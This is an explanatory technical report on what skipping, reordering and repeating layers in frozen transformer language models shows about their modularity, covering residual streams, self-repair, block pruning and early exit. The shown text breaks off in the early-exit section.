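# What skipping, reordering and repeating layers reveals about modularity in transformer language models

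## How layers are connected, and what changes when the connection is altered

A large language model predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Most current models are transformers, neural networks that process text in a stack of layers, each with its own learned weights. Normally, every piece of text goes through every layer once, from first to last. Researchers can change that route while keeping the weights unchanged, or "frozen", by skipping a layer, running two layers in reverse order, or sending a later layer's output back into an earlier one. Many models still produce sensible text after such changes, and a few answer benchmark questions more accurately than before. These experiments bear on the long-standing question of whether training a neural network produces parts with separate jobs, which an engineer could remove, move or reuse, or one entangled computation.

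### A token's path through the model

Before the model runs, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An embedding table supplies a vector for each token. In Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta with 32 layers, each vector has 4,096 numbers. The vectors then pass through the layers, each of which has two parts. In a "decoder-only" transformer, the usual kind, the attention part gathers information for each token only from that token and earlier ones. The feed-forward part, or MLP, processes each token separately. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

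A layer does not replace the vector that enters it. It computes an update and adds it:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(x_l)$$

Here $x_l$ is the vector entering layer $l$, and $F_l(x_l)$ is the layer's residual update. (Strictly, $x_l$ stands for the vectors of all the tokens together, since attention mixes them.) Applying the equation from the first layer to the last gives

$$x_L = x_0 + F_0(x_0) + F_1(x_1) + \dots + F_{L-1}(x_{L-1})$$

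so the readout works on the embedding plus the sum of every update. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own. Each layer reads from it by multiplying it by one matrix, and writes to it by adding a result that has gone through another.

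In a stack without the addition, where $x_{l+1} = F_l(x_l)$, layer 10 receives only the output of layer 9, so removing a layer breaks the only path from input to output. The difference between the two designs first appeared in image recognition. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) recounts that Veit and colleagues found in 2016 that image networks with such additive connections kept working after layers were deleted, while networks without them did not.

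Addition also lets distant layers interact directly. Elhage and colleagues multiply the output weights of one layer by the input weights of any later one, and call the product "virtual weights". It measures how much the later layer reads of what the earlier one wrote. Two layers can also operate without interacting, since an attention head often works in only 64 of the stream's dimensions and two heads can easily write to subspaces that do not overlap. What a layer writes stays in the stream until another layer writes its negative. Elhage and colleagues developed this account on models with at most two layers and no MLPs, so for a large model it describes how layers can interact but does not establish which layers actually read from which.

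The position of layer normalisation matters too. This operation rescales a vector to a standard size. In the "pre-norm" design common in current models a layer computes, in the notation of Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*,

$$L(x) = x + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}_1(x)) + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}_2(x + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}_1(x))))$$

In the pre-norm design, each part reads a normalised copy of $x$, but $x$ itself is passed on unchanged. The older "post-norm" design normalises the sum, so every layer rescales everything that earlier layers added. Pre-norm avoids this rescaling, so each layer's output remains a separate term in the sum that every later layer receives. One indirect coupling remains, because a very large output changes the overall size of the stream and therefore the scale at which later layers read everything else.

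### Two layers, rearranged

Let $F_1$ and $F_2$ be the updates of two neighbouring layers, and let $x$ be the vector entering the pair. Skipping a layer means the stream passes it unchanged. Swapping two layers means running them in reverse order. In the numbering used in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024), swapping layers 3 and 4 gives 1-2-4-3-5, while skipping layer 3 gives 1-2-4-5. Naive repetition runs the pair a second time on its own output, with the updates at full strength.

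| Arrangement | Output |
|---|---|
| Normal | $y = x + F_1(x) + F_2(x + F_1(x))$ |
| Layer 1 skipped | $x + F_2(x)$ |
| Layer 2 skipped | $x + F_1(x)$ |
| Swapped | $x + F_2(x) + F_1(x + F_2(x))$ |
| Pair repeated | $y + F_1(y) + F_2(y + F_1(y))$ |

The normal and swapped rows contain the same two functions. They differ only in what goes into each. To see how much that matters, use the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how a small change in a function's input changes its output. Write $J_1$ and $J_2$ for the Jacobians of the two updates at $x$. (Some papers, among them *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026), use the word for the whole layer, which adds the identity matrix.) For a small $F_1(x)$,

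$$F_2(x + F_1(x)) \approx F_2(x) + J_2F_1(x)$$

and the same holds with the layers exchanged. Dropping the argument $x$:

$$\text{normal} \approx x + F_1 + F_2 + J_2F_1$$

$$\text{swapped} \approx x + F_1 + F_2 + J_1F_2$$

$$\text{normal} - \text{swapped} \approx J_2F_1 - J_1F_2$$

Swapping layers 1 and 2 keeps both updates but replaces $J_2F_1$, the response of layer 2 to layer 1's update, with $J_1F_2$, the response of layer 1 to layer 2's update. In theory, skipping layer 1 does more harm, because it removes $F_1$ as well as $J_2F_1$. This fits what Lad and colleagues observed in the middle layers of their models, where swapping neighbouring layers did less harm than deleting a layer.

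Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, derives the same difference and points out that it can be small for several reasons. The Jacobians may be small, or the two layers may do nearly the same thing, so that $J_2F_1$ and $J_1F_2$ cancel even though each layer depends heavily on the other's update. The terms may also cancel for layers whose updates are quite different. A harmless swap is therefore evidence that the two cross terms nearly match, which is weaker than evidence that neither layer depends on the other. Garcia separates swapping from replacement, which copies one layer's weights into the other's slot. Replacing layer 1 with a copy of layer 2 introduces an error of roughly $F_1 - F_2$, so it tests whether the layers do the same job, and a pair can pass one test and fail the other.

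In many models, a layer responds directly to the output of the layer before it. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the updates of adjacent layers over about 100,000 tokens and found that the updates point partly in opposite directions in five of seven open model families. Their average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where −1 would mean exact opposition and unrelated vectors of this dimension would give about 0. When the researchers scaled one layer's update up or down before the next layer received it, the opposition grew or shrank almost in proportion. This is good evidence that the second layer responds to the first, rather than both reflecting a shared cause. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show this pattern.

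Patrawala and colleagues also broke a layer's update down into 4,096 perpendicular directions and examined the fifty that accounted for the largest shares of it. In layer pairs with this opposition, the next layer's response in those directions clustered around −1, a complete reversal, with a smaller cluster near +0.5. Where the response is −1, the effect of skipping layer 1, $F_1 + J_2F_1$, is zero, because layer 2 would have erased what layer 1 wrote in that direction. Swapping the layers leaves that content in place, because layer 2 has already run when layer 1 writes it. The fifty directions account for only about 15% of the update's variance, however, so most of the interaction remains unexamined.

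The first-order expansion holds only when updates are small and the Jacobians do not stretch small changes much. Garcia's measurements, averaged over ten prompts, show where that is plausible. In GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer OpenAI model from 2019, the largest factor by which a Jacobian could stretch a small change fell from about 18 in the first layer to about 0.75 in layer 20 (counting from 0), then rose to 2.2 in the last. In Pythia-410M, a research model with the same number of layers, it fell to about 1 at layer 12, then rose to 12 by the last layer. These results suggest that the first-order argument is fairly reliable in the middle of a model, but unreliable at the first layer and in the later layers of a model like Pythia.

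Repetition needs one more symbol. Let $G(x)$ be the whole change that a block, meaning a contiguous run of layers, makes to the stream. One pass gives $x + G(x)$, and two passes give

$$x + G(x) + G(x + G(x)) \approx x + 2G + J_GG$$

where $J_G$ is the Jacobian of $G$. A 2026 blog post, *The hidden graphs behind residual connections*, reaches the same leading term: the second pass adds roughly the first pass's change over again. Everything of interest about repetition then lies in two places, the effect of the doubling on later layers and the correction $J_GG$, through which the block responds to its own earlier output.

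### A worked example

A stream with three coordinates, starting at (1, 0, 0), can show all of this. One layer, the writer, adds 0.5 times coordinate 1 to coordinate 2. The other, the reader, adds 0.4 times coordinate 2 to coordinate 3.

| Layers run, in order | Result |
|---|---|
| Writer, reader | (1, 0.5, 0.2) |
| Reader, writer | (1, 0.5, 0) |
| Reader only | (1, 0, 0) |
| Writer only | (1, 0.5, 0) |
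| Reader, writer, reader, writer | (1, 1.0, 0.2) |
| Writer, reader, writer, reader | (1, 1.0, 0.6) |

When the writer runs first, the reader reads 0.5 from coordinate 2 and adds 0.2 to coordinate 3. If the reader runs first, coordinate 2 is still 0, so it adds nothing. The two outputs differ by (0, 0, 0.2). Both layers are linear, so the expansion has no error and this difference is exactly $J_2F_1 - J_1F_2$, with the writer as layer 1. For this input, swapping the layers changes the output as much as skipping the reader.

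When the reader-first pair runs a second time, the reader reads the writer's 0.5 and adds the missing 0.2 to coordinate 3. But the writer has also run twice, so coordinate 2 ends at 1.0 instead of the 0.5 left by a single pass in the normal order. Repeating the pair in its normal order overshoots further. Coordinate 3 triples, because the reader runs twice and reads a doubled input the second time. Because of this overshoot, Chen and colleagues add only a fraction of a block's change at each pass, a method this report calls damped repetition.

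Suppose the second layer read coordinate 1 instead of coordinate 2. Either order would then give (1, 0.5, 0.4), but running the pair twice would give (1, 1.0, 0.8). Swapping two layers can therefore leave the output unchanged even when repeating them changes it.

### Blocks, circuits and modules

A block is defined only by where its layers are, so layers 45 to 51 form a block whatever they compute. (Many papers use the word for a single layer.) A circuit is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation, and these can be in different layers. One circuit might join an attention head in layer 3 to an MLP in layer 20 and involve nothing in between. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) defines a circuit more strictly. Researchers represent the model as a graph, with attention heads and MLPs as nodes and the flow of information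 between them as edges. The circuit for a task is the smallest part of the graph that reproduces the model's behaviour on that task when researchers disable everything else.

*MechRL* (2026) treats the size of a circuit's units as a modelling decision and uses attention heads and MLPs, while others use single neurons. To test a candidate circuit, the same paper overwrites every edge outside it with values from a run on a corrupted input, then measures how much the predictions change. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) notes that the result can also depend heavily on the performance measure and the cut-off. Some writers on layer repetition call a whole block a circuit. This is a stronger claim than it sounds, because a block contains thousands of components and an experiment on the whole block cannot show which of them matter.

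A module is a part that does its own job and can be removed, reused or reconnected with limited effect on the rest. This definition concerns the effects of intervention, and a circuit can fail to meet it. In the example above, the writer and reader form a circuit that carries a fifth of coordinate 1 into coordinate 3. The reader is fairly modular under removal, since coordinate 2 stays the same without it. Removing the writer, however, also silences the reader. The pair is a poor module for reuse because every further pass disturbs coordinate 2. Researchers dispute which kinds of modularity the evidence supports in real models.

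### Measuring the effect

Three measures recur. The first is KL divergence, which compares the next-token probabilities of the original model, $p$, with those of the altered one, $q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and experimenters average the result over many positions or prompts. A value of zero means no change. If the original model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the altered model gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.09. For replacement, Garcia treats an average below 0.05 as negligible and one of 0.10 or more as a sign that two layers compute different things, but these cut-offs are conventions. An average can also hide much larger changes on individual prompts. For the most interchangeable pair of layers Garcia found in GPT-2 Medium, the mean divergence was 0.036, but the worst prompt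 gave 0.25.

The second measure is agreement on the top token, the share of positions at which both models rank the same token first. Lad and colleagues call this relative accuracy. The top token can stay the same even when the KL divergence is noticeable, as in the example just given. It can also change when the divergence is under 0.001, as it would if the probabilities of two leading tokens moved from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51.

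Both measures take the original model as the standard, so an altered model that corrected one of the original's mistakes would score as damaged. To test claims that repetition helps, researchers instead use benchmark accuracy, the share of questions with known answers that a model gets right. This measure is noisier, since a test set may hold only a few hundred questions. The comparison can also be unfair, because repeating layers uses more computation than the original model, while skipping or swapping them does not. *There Is No Free Loop* (Sukthanker and Cameron, 2026) estimates that running $m$ of a model's $N$ layers a second time multiplies the computation per token by $(N+m)/N$. Nine extra layer passes in the 36-layer Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, therefore add 25% to the computation for every token. A model with repeated layers may score higher than the original and still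 be a bad use of computation.

### An input the layer never met in training

Suppose a frozen model runs layers 45 to 51 twice. On the second pass, layer 45 receives the output of layer 51, although its weights were trained only on the output of layer 44. Swapping two layers causes the same mismatch on a smaller scale, since the earlier layer then receives the later one's output. Layer 52 also receives unfamiliar input, because the stream now contains the block's change twice. Chen and colleagues illustrate this problem of repeated changes with a tiny trained network with three residual layers in the middle. Running those layers twice raised the error from 0.015 to 2.88, and running them eight times raised it to 335.

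The residual stream may partly explain why large models often keep working after such changes. When layers 45 to 51 are repeated, layer 45 receives the output of layer 51, which still contains layer 45's original input plus the updates of seven layers. If those updates together are 0.3 times as long as the original vector and perpendicular to it, the old and new inputs have a cosine similarity of 0.96. Layer 45 would then receive something close to its usual input. However, the layer may depend on exactly the few directions in which the two vectors differ, and *The hidden graphs behind residual connections* warns that a large component common to all tokens can be enough to raise cosine similarity.

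Even if repeated layers received closely matching inputs on both passes, that would explain only why the model still works, not why a second pass could improve an answer. To improve it, weights trained at one depth must usefully process a hidden state from another depth, which ordinary training never requires them to do.

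## Deleting one layer or swapping two neighbours, and what makes up for the loss

Researchers deleted layers from image networks years before they did the same to large language models. Those experiments produced an explanation of why a network can work without some of its layers. Language model researchers still use this explanation, although it fits some of their later findings badly.

### Deletion and reordering in image networks

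Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, trained a 110-layer network to classify small photographs. Its layers formed 54 modules, each adding its output to a running sum. After training, they removed one module at a time. Removing one of the few modules that reduce the image's resolution raised the error modestly, and removing any other module made no noticeable difference. In VGG, an older design without the additive connections, removing any one of 15 layers reduced accuracy to chance. A 200-layer residual network trained on a larger image collection behaved much like the 110-layer one. Veit and colleagues did not use stochastic depth, a method that drops layers at random during training, so special training does not explain the result.

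Their explanation comes from writing out the sum. For two modules $f_1$ and $f_2$ and an input $y_0$,

$$y_2 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2(y_0 + f_1(y_0))$$

In a network with two residual modules, information can reach the output by four paths: through neither module, through only the first, through only the second, or through both. Each extra module doubles the count, so $n$ modules give $2^n$ paths, and removing one module removes half of them. VGG has a single path, so removing any layer breaks it.

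Deleting one module removes half of all paths, but it removes a much larger share of the long paths than of the short ones. A path that runs through $k$ of the $n$ modules survives the removal of a random module with probability $(n-k)/n$. With 54 modules, a path through 5 of them survives 91% of the time, while a path through 27, the average length, survives half the time. Removing one module would therefore do little harm to a network that relied mainly on its short paths.

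Veit and colleagues found some evidence of such reliance in the gradient, the signal that tells each weight how to change during training. When they sent gradients back along randomly chosen paths, the signal shrank roughly exponentially with the number of modules on the path. After accounting for the number of paths of each length, they concluded that most of the gradient in the 110-layer network came through paths only 10 to 34 layers deep.

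"Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks" also tested removing several modules at once and, separately, swapping random pairs. The error rose smoothly in both cases. With ten modules gone, only about one path in a thousand remains, yet the error was still around 0.2. The title compares these networks to ensembles, groups of models that vote on the answer, because an ensemble also gets worse gradually as it loses members.

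These results do not require the ensemble interpretation. Many systems that are not ensembles also degrade smoothly. The paths are also not separate calculations, because $f_2$ processes the sum $y_0 + f_1(y_0)$ as a whole, and a nonlinear function of a sum does not split into one piece per path. The measurement of short paths concerned the training signal, not each path's contribution to the trained network's output.

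Two other papers from 2016 took up the idea. *Multi-Residual Networks* describes a 14-layer network with ten residual functions side by side in each module and as many parameters as a 110-layer network. Its error on the same photographs was 6.42%, against 6.61% and 6.37% for two versions of the 110-layer network. An 8-layer version did worse, at 7.37%. A shallow, wide network can therefore perform about as well as a deep one, but this does not establish that the deep network relies mainly on its short paths. In *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, Littwin and Wolf (2016) used a mathematical model borrowed from physics to argue that the ensemble changes during training. At first, most of it lies at less than half the network's depth, and then it grows steadily deeper. In their account, the scaling that normalisation introduces mainly controls this change. If they are right, additive connections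 alone do not determine how much a trained network depends on its long paths.

### The same tests on language models

An appendix to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports the effect of deleting single layers from transformers. Only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other layer barely raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Veit and colleagues had also found the first layer unusually important in image networks.

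Lad and colleagues ran a broader study on 16 models from five families (GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5), with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They deleted and swapped every layer in eight of these, four GPT-2 and four Pythia, and measured the effects on one million tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection. They deleted layers by zero ablation, which sets a layer's residual update to zero and is equivalent to skipping it.

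Without any retraining, the altered models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. This range must exclude the first layer, because deleting or moving it was catastrophic in every model. The predictions then spread thinly over many tokens rather than collapsing onto one repeated token, as if the model had almost no information about the text. Scores on three benchmarks of common sense, school science and word prediction followed a similar pattern across depth. At the low end of the range, changing one or two of a model's 12 to 48 layers removed more than a quarter of its accuracy, which is a considerable loss, so "robust" here means only that the model still works.

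Swapping the last two layers did damage similar to that at the first layer in some models, but the GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions. The damaged models must be Pythia models, since this part of the study covered only GPT-2 and Pythia. This agrees with Garcia's measurements, in which the last layer of a Pythia model could amplify small changes far more than the last layer of GPT-2 Medium.

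In the middle of the models, swaps did less harm than deletions, as earlier work on vision transformers had also found. Lad and colleagues take this as a sign that some operations commute, meaning their order does not matter, though they say this needs more experiments. As Garcia argued, a harmless swap could also mean that the two layers do nearly the same thing.

An appendix helps to separate these possibilities. For Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL, the researchers compared what each attention part and each MLP wrote to the residual stream before and after a swap. Moved parts generally wrote something close to their usual output. In the earlier middle layers, however, when an MLP moved one place forward in the order, its output was even closer to the usual output of the MLP it displaced than to its own. Neighbouring MLPs at that depth apparently do overlapping work. This resemblance dropped sharply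 about halfway through the models. Later MLPs still wrote much the same thing wherever they ran, and their output was nearly perpendicular to their neighbours'. An early swap may therefore be tolerable because the layers can stand in for each other, and a late one because the layers do different jobs that hardly interfere.

In the second half of GPT-2 XL, the outputs of neighbouring attention parts became more alike, but in Pythia 1.4B they became less alike and more sensitive to position. Lad and colleagues did not isolate the cause. They suggest that GPT-2 XL's extra layers (it has 48 and Pythia 1.4B has 24) let it refine its predictions more gradually, which would make its attention parts more redundant.

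### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues found that deleting some layers does more harm than deleting others, which suggests that the layers do not all do the same kind of work. They also found that neighbouring layers fall into clusters whose members have similar internal representations. From these findings, they proposed that a model works through four stages.

They call the opening stage **detokenization** because the model joins tokens into the words and names they belong to. They regard the very first layer as almost an extension of the embedding table, which would explain why later layers do not work properly without it. In the early layers, attention heads attend mostly to the last few tokens, and this bias weakens with depth. Some heads specialise in multi-token words. Head 5 in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B, for example, moves information from the earlier tokens of a word such as "refurbishments"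 to its final token. It did not do this on random tokens that formed no word.

The next stage is **feature engineering**, in which the model builds up information about meaning but has not yet settled on a next token. The researchers trained a simple linear classifier on each layer's hidden states to decide whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, such as "bank" in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell. However, it ranged only from a little over 50% to somewhat above 60% on a question with two possible answers, so the evidence is weaker than the shape of the curve suggests. They also used the logit lens, which applies the model's unembedding to the residual stream of an intermediate layer to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. At this stage, the predictions were still very uncertain.

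During **prediction ensembling**, which starts around the model's midpoint, the logit-lens predictions converge on the final one. Lad and colleagues link this to "prediction neurons", MLP neurons whose output weights raise the scores of a small set of tokens. These neurons start to appear around the middle of the model and are densest at about 85% of its depth, and the predictions converge fastest where their density is rising. In GPT-2 XL, the researchers took 32 prediction and suppression neurons and tried to predict from their activity whether the next token would end in "-ing". Groups of neurons did better than single ones and sometimes better than the model's own top prediction. If several weak signals add up to one answer, the model could tolerate losing any single layer, which would help explain the deletion results.

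The June 2025 version of the paper calls the last stage **residual sharpening**. In the final layers, "suppression neurons", which lower the scores of particular tokens, outnumber prediction neurons, and the MLPs write their largest updates. The researchers also ran each of five consecutive layers twice before moving to the next, in the order 5-5-6-6-7-7 and so on. Repeating layers in the later half of the models made predictions more confident, and benchmark scores also rose when the repeated layers were 80–90% of the way through. Confidence alone would be poor evidence of better processing, because doubling the updates that favour one token can raise confidence whether or not that token is right.

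Most of the evidence for the stages is that several changes, such as a shift in neuron types or a fall in uncertainty, happen at the same depth. This evidence describes an average model better than it explains any one prediction. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are approximate, that one layer may take part in several stages, and that individual tokens may deviate from the overall pattern. When Lad, Lee and colleagues (2025) published the work at the NeurIPS conference as *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, they renamed the last stage "residual calibration" and changed "framework" in the June version's abstract to "hypothesis". The figure of 72–95% stayed the same.

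To explain the robustness, Lad and colleagues return to Veit's idea. They suggest that residual connections let training build shallow sub-networks that work in parallel, so no single layer is indispensable. Deletion would then be tolerable even if the remaining layers carried on exactly as before, although some of them do change their behaviour.

### How later components restore what an earlier one supplied

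Self-repair occurs when later components make up part of the effect lost by removing an earlier one. Experimenters detect it by comparing two measurements of the same component. The direct effect is how much the component's output adds to the predicted token's score when it goes straight to the final readout. The total effect is how far that score falls when the experimenter removes the component and lets every later layer react. If later layers depended on the component's output, the total effect should be at least as large as the direct effect.

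McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind found the opposite in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). They tested a 7-billion-parameter model of the Chinchilla family on prompts that require a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. They applied the following procedure separately to the attention parts and the MLPs.

1. Run the model on the prompt and note the token it ranks first ("baseball").
2. Multiply one part's output by the unembedding matrix to get its direct effect on that token's score. The final normalisation divides the whole stream by a measure of its size, so the researchers held this divisor at its value from the normal run. With the divisor fixed, the contributions of all the parts simply add up.
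3. Remove the part by replacing its output with the output it gave on a different prompt, and repeat with 15 such replacements to average out the noise.
4. Record how far the score falls, which is the total effect.
5. Measure the direct effect of every later part again, and see which ones have changed.

For most prompts and most layers, the direct effect exceeded the total effect, and outside the late layers the two measures hardly correlated. The cause appeared in step 5, where removing the attention part of layer 18 on one prompt made the attention part of layer 20 contribute much more to the correct answer, while the other attention parts barely changed. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads, and noted that the recovery is incomplete on average.

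The late MLPs also reacted, but differently. In the normal run, several of them lowered the leading token's score. With the attention part removed, there was less to lower and they lowered it less, which accounts for part of the apparent repair.

A numerical example, with invented values, shows how the pieces combine.

| Contribution to the score of "baseball" | Normal run | Attention part removed |
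|---|---|---|
| The removed attention part | 3.0 | 0 |
| A later attention part | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| A late MLP | −2.0 | −1.2 |
| Everything else | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sum | 10.0 | 9.3 |
| Sum after the final normalisation adjusts | 10.0 | 9.7 |

The removed part had a direct effect of 3.0, but the sum falls by only 0.7 because the later attention part restores 1.5 and the MLP restores 0.8. The last row adds the effect of normalisation. If the missing output was perpendicular to the rest of the stream and 0.3 times as long, the stream is now about 4% shorter. The final normalisation therefore divides by a smaller number, every remaining contribution grows by about 4%, and the score rises back to 9.7 without any later component computing anything new. If the missing output instead pointed against the rest of the stream, removing it makes the stream longer and shrinks every other contribution.

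Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from models of several families and sizes. They found self-repair across these models, but it was imperfect and noisy. It usually restored less than the head had contributed, though on some prompts it restored more. They identified two mechanisms that contribute to it. One is the change in the final normalisation. The other is what they call anti-erasure, in which small sets of neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output cancel less when the head is removed. The MLPs that cancel less in the Chinchilla model seem to do the same thing on a larger scale.

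It is unclear why training would produce self-repair, since layers never go missing in normal use. Dropout, which forces a network to cope with missing parts by switching off random units during training, cannot be necessary, because McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without it. Rushing and Nanda favour iterative inference, though more as a speculation than a conclusion. They suggest that each layer moves the stream a little closer to a good prediction from wherever it happens to be, so if one layer is missing, the next layers have a larger gap to close and make larger changes. This explains self-repair well, but it fits less well with McGrath and colleagues' examples, where one attention part took over and its neighbours hardly changed. That looks more like a specific backup, though they call those examples largely anecdotal.

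Self-repair also counts against a strict ensemble reading. The members of an ensemble compute their outputs independently, so removing one leaves the others' outputs unchanged. In McGrath's example, however, the attention part of layer 20 changed its output in response to the deletion.

### Evidence from newer models

The closest test on newer models comes from Patrawala and colleagues, who found that adjacent layers partly oppose each other. When they removed one layer's update entirely from the next layer's input, the opposition disappeared. In some cases it reversed, and the next layer wrote a vector that pointed partly in the direction of the missing update, most strongly in the earlier layers. Anti-erasure alone, in which a layer merely stops cancelling, would raise the similarity between the two updates to about zero. A positive similarity means that the next layer supplied some of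 the missing content itself. Patrawala and colleagues are cautious about the result because complete removal puts the model in a state that never occurs in training or normal use. They add that the compensation may be unrelated to the ordinary correction between layers.

They also traced which parts make the correction. An MLP's output tends to oppose the outputs of both the preceding MLP and the preceding attention part, while attention outputs tend to reinforce one another. So MLPs do most of the cancelling here, as they did in the Chinchilla model. The correction also varies with the text. On average, about 12 of the 31 pairs of adjacent layers in Llama 3.1 8B showed clear opposition at a line break, but fewer than 8 did at the word "sustainability". The count rose by about one for every additional thousand tokens of preceding text.

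To explain this, Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer writes features for several interpretations of a token, and the next layer, which has more context, removes the wrong ones. At the final "202" of "1,808,202", for instance, a layer might write features for hundreds, thousands and millions, and the next might delete those for hundreds and thousands. They did not test this idea. If it is right, the next layer would have removed some of what a deleted layer would have written, so losing that part does no harm.

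However, immediate correction cannot be the general reason why models survive deletion. Patrawala and colleagues found no consistent correction in GPT-2, yet Lad and colleagues could delete middle layers from GPT-2 models with limited damage. Something else must protect these models, possibly overlapping work between layers, slower repair or small updates.

### Reading a small deletion effect

If deleting layer 18 of a model barely changes its predictions, that is weak evidence that the layer does nothing. The layer may write almost nothing, but it may also write something important that layer 20 supplies when layer 18 is deleted, or something that layer 19 would have erased. Or the layer may be essential for one token in a hundred and unimportant for the rest, in which case an average over a million tokens will barely show its effect.

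Further measurements can narrow the possibilities. The length of the layer's update shows whether it writes anything substantial. Its direct effect shows whether that output raises the score of the final answer, although a layer with no direct effect can still supply information that later layers need. The spread of the effect across tokens shows whether the average hides a few large losses. Deleting a layer together with its suspected backup can show whether one compensates for the other. If removing layer 18 or layer 20 alone costs 0.1 on some measure of error and removing both costs 2, each was compensating for the loss of the other. McGrath and colleagues say that experiments of this kind are needed to settle whether the compensating part restores only the score of the answer or also the features that other layers would have read, which their own experiments left open. Removing long runs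 of layers, which the next section covers, is a cruder version of the same test.

A large deletion effect can also mislead. Zero ablation removes everything a layer writes, including any part that is the same for every input. Later layers were trained with that constant part present, so removing it may disrupt them even if the layer contributed nothing specific to the text. Replacing the output with its average, or with the output from another prompt as McGrath and colleagues did, avoids much of this problem. Lad and colleagues chose zero ablation so that their deletions would match their swaps, so their figures may overstate how much of the harm comes from losing information about the text.

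Self-repair also complicates the search for modules, because removing a module should have limited effect on the rest of the network. When layer 20 changes its output because layer 18 is missing, the effect is not limited, even if the final prediction makes it look that way. Two layers that operate independently and two that compensate for each other can get the same deletion score, but they should behave differently when a block runs twice. A layer that adjusts to its input will also adjust to the doubled content, but in Patrawala and colleagues' experiments, the next layer's ability to correct an update began to fail once the update exceeded double strength.

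## Skipping many layers, and which tasks suffer

Later layers can partly compensate for the loss of one layer, but far fewer remain to do so when ten or twenty neighbouring layers are removed. Engineers first removed whole blocks of layers to make models smaller and cheaper to run, and early results suggested that up to half of some models was superfluous. Later studies tested arithmetic, programming and long chains of reasoning, and found that models failed at these tasks after losing far fewer layers.

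### Choosing a block to remove

A block should be safe to skip if the residual stream leaves it much as it entered. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, turned this idea into a procedure. They ran a model on ordinary web text and recorded the stream at every layer. For each possible block of $n$ layers, they computed the angular distance between $x_\ell$, the vector entering the block, and $x_{\ell+n}$, the vector leaving it:

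$$d = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{x_\ell \cdot x_{\ell+n}}{\|x_\ell\|\,\|x_{\ell+n}\|}\right)$$

The fraction in brackets is the cosine similarity. The distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way, 0.5 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are opposite. A cosine similarity of 0.96 gives a distance of about 0.09. The researchers used only the last token's vector, since no other token's vector can depend on the whole text. They averaged the distance over 10,000 samples, removed the block with the smallest average, and fed the block's input to the next remaining layer.

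This measure is based on cosine similarity, so it ignores any change in the vector's length and can miss a small component that a later layer needs.

Gromov and colleagues applied the procedure to seven models with 32 to 80 layers. Distances were generally smallest among the deeper layers, except that blocks containing the last layer changed the stream a great deal. They then tested the shortened models on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions with four answer choices. As they removed more layers, accuracy stayed nearly flat and then dropped abruptly to about 25%, the score for guessing. The drop came after they removed 45–55% of the layers in the Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. Llama 2 70B could lose about 30 of its 80 layers with little effect on its score.

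The researchers also retrained the shortened models briefly, a step they call healing. They used 164 or 328 million tokens of web text, a tiny amount compared with the two trillion used to train Llama 2. Healing delayed the collapse on MMLU only slightly, but it helped next-token prediction much more. Without healing, the prediction error jumped to the level of random guessing at about the same point as the MMLU collapse. After healing, the error rose slowly and steadily, with no jump even where MMLU accuracy fell to chance.

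Gromov and colleagues also tried cutting the deepest layers except the last one. Before healing, this did far more harm than removing the block with the smallest angular distance. After healing, the two methods performed almost equally. They conclude that healing repairs the mismatch between the layers on either side of the cut and does not teach the model anything new. The choice of block matters a great deal for a frozen model, which does not get this repair.

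In two of their tests, the layers did not seem superfluous. Accuracy fell as soon as they removed any layers from Llama 2 70B, both on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, and on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. The deeper layers might matter for reasoning, or whenever a model has to write many tokens before its answer. To find out, the researchers had the model write out its reasoning on MMLU questions before answering. Accuracy again held up when they removed layers, so they favoured the first explanation. However, this test was weak because writing out its reasoning did not help even the intact model, which scored only about 43% that way, compared with 69% when it answered directly.

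### Stopping early

Early exit skips every layer after a chosen depth and sends the stream straight to the unembedding. This is a harsher change than removing a middle block, because training adapted the unembedding only to the output of the last layers. *LayerSkip* (Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) examined how early a model could stop. On one programming prompt, the first version of Llama 7B needed an average of 23.45 of its 32 layers to settle on its final choice of token, so even a perfect stopping rule would have saved only about a quarter of the computation. The word "for" at the start of a loop needed all 32 layers, even though it is easy to predict.

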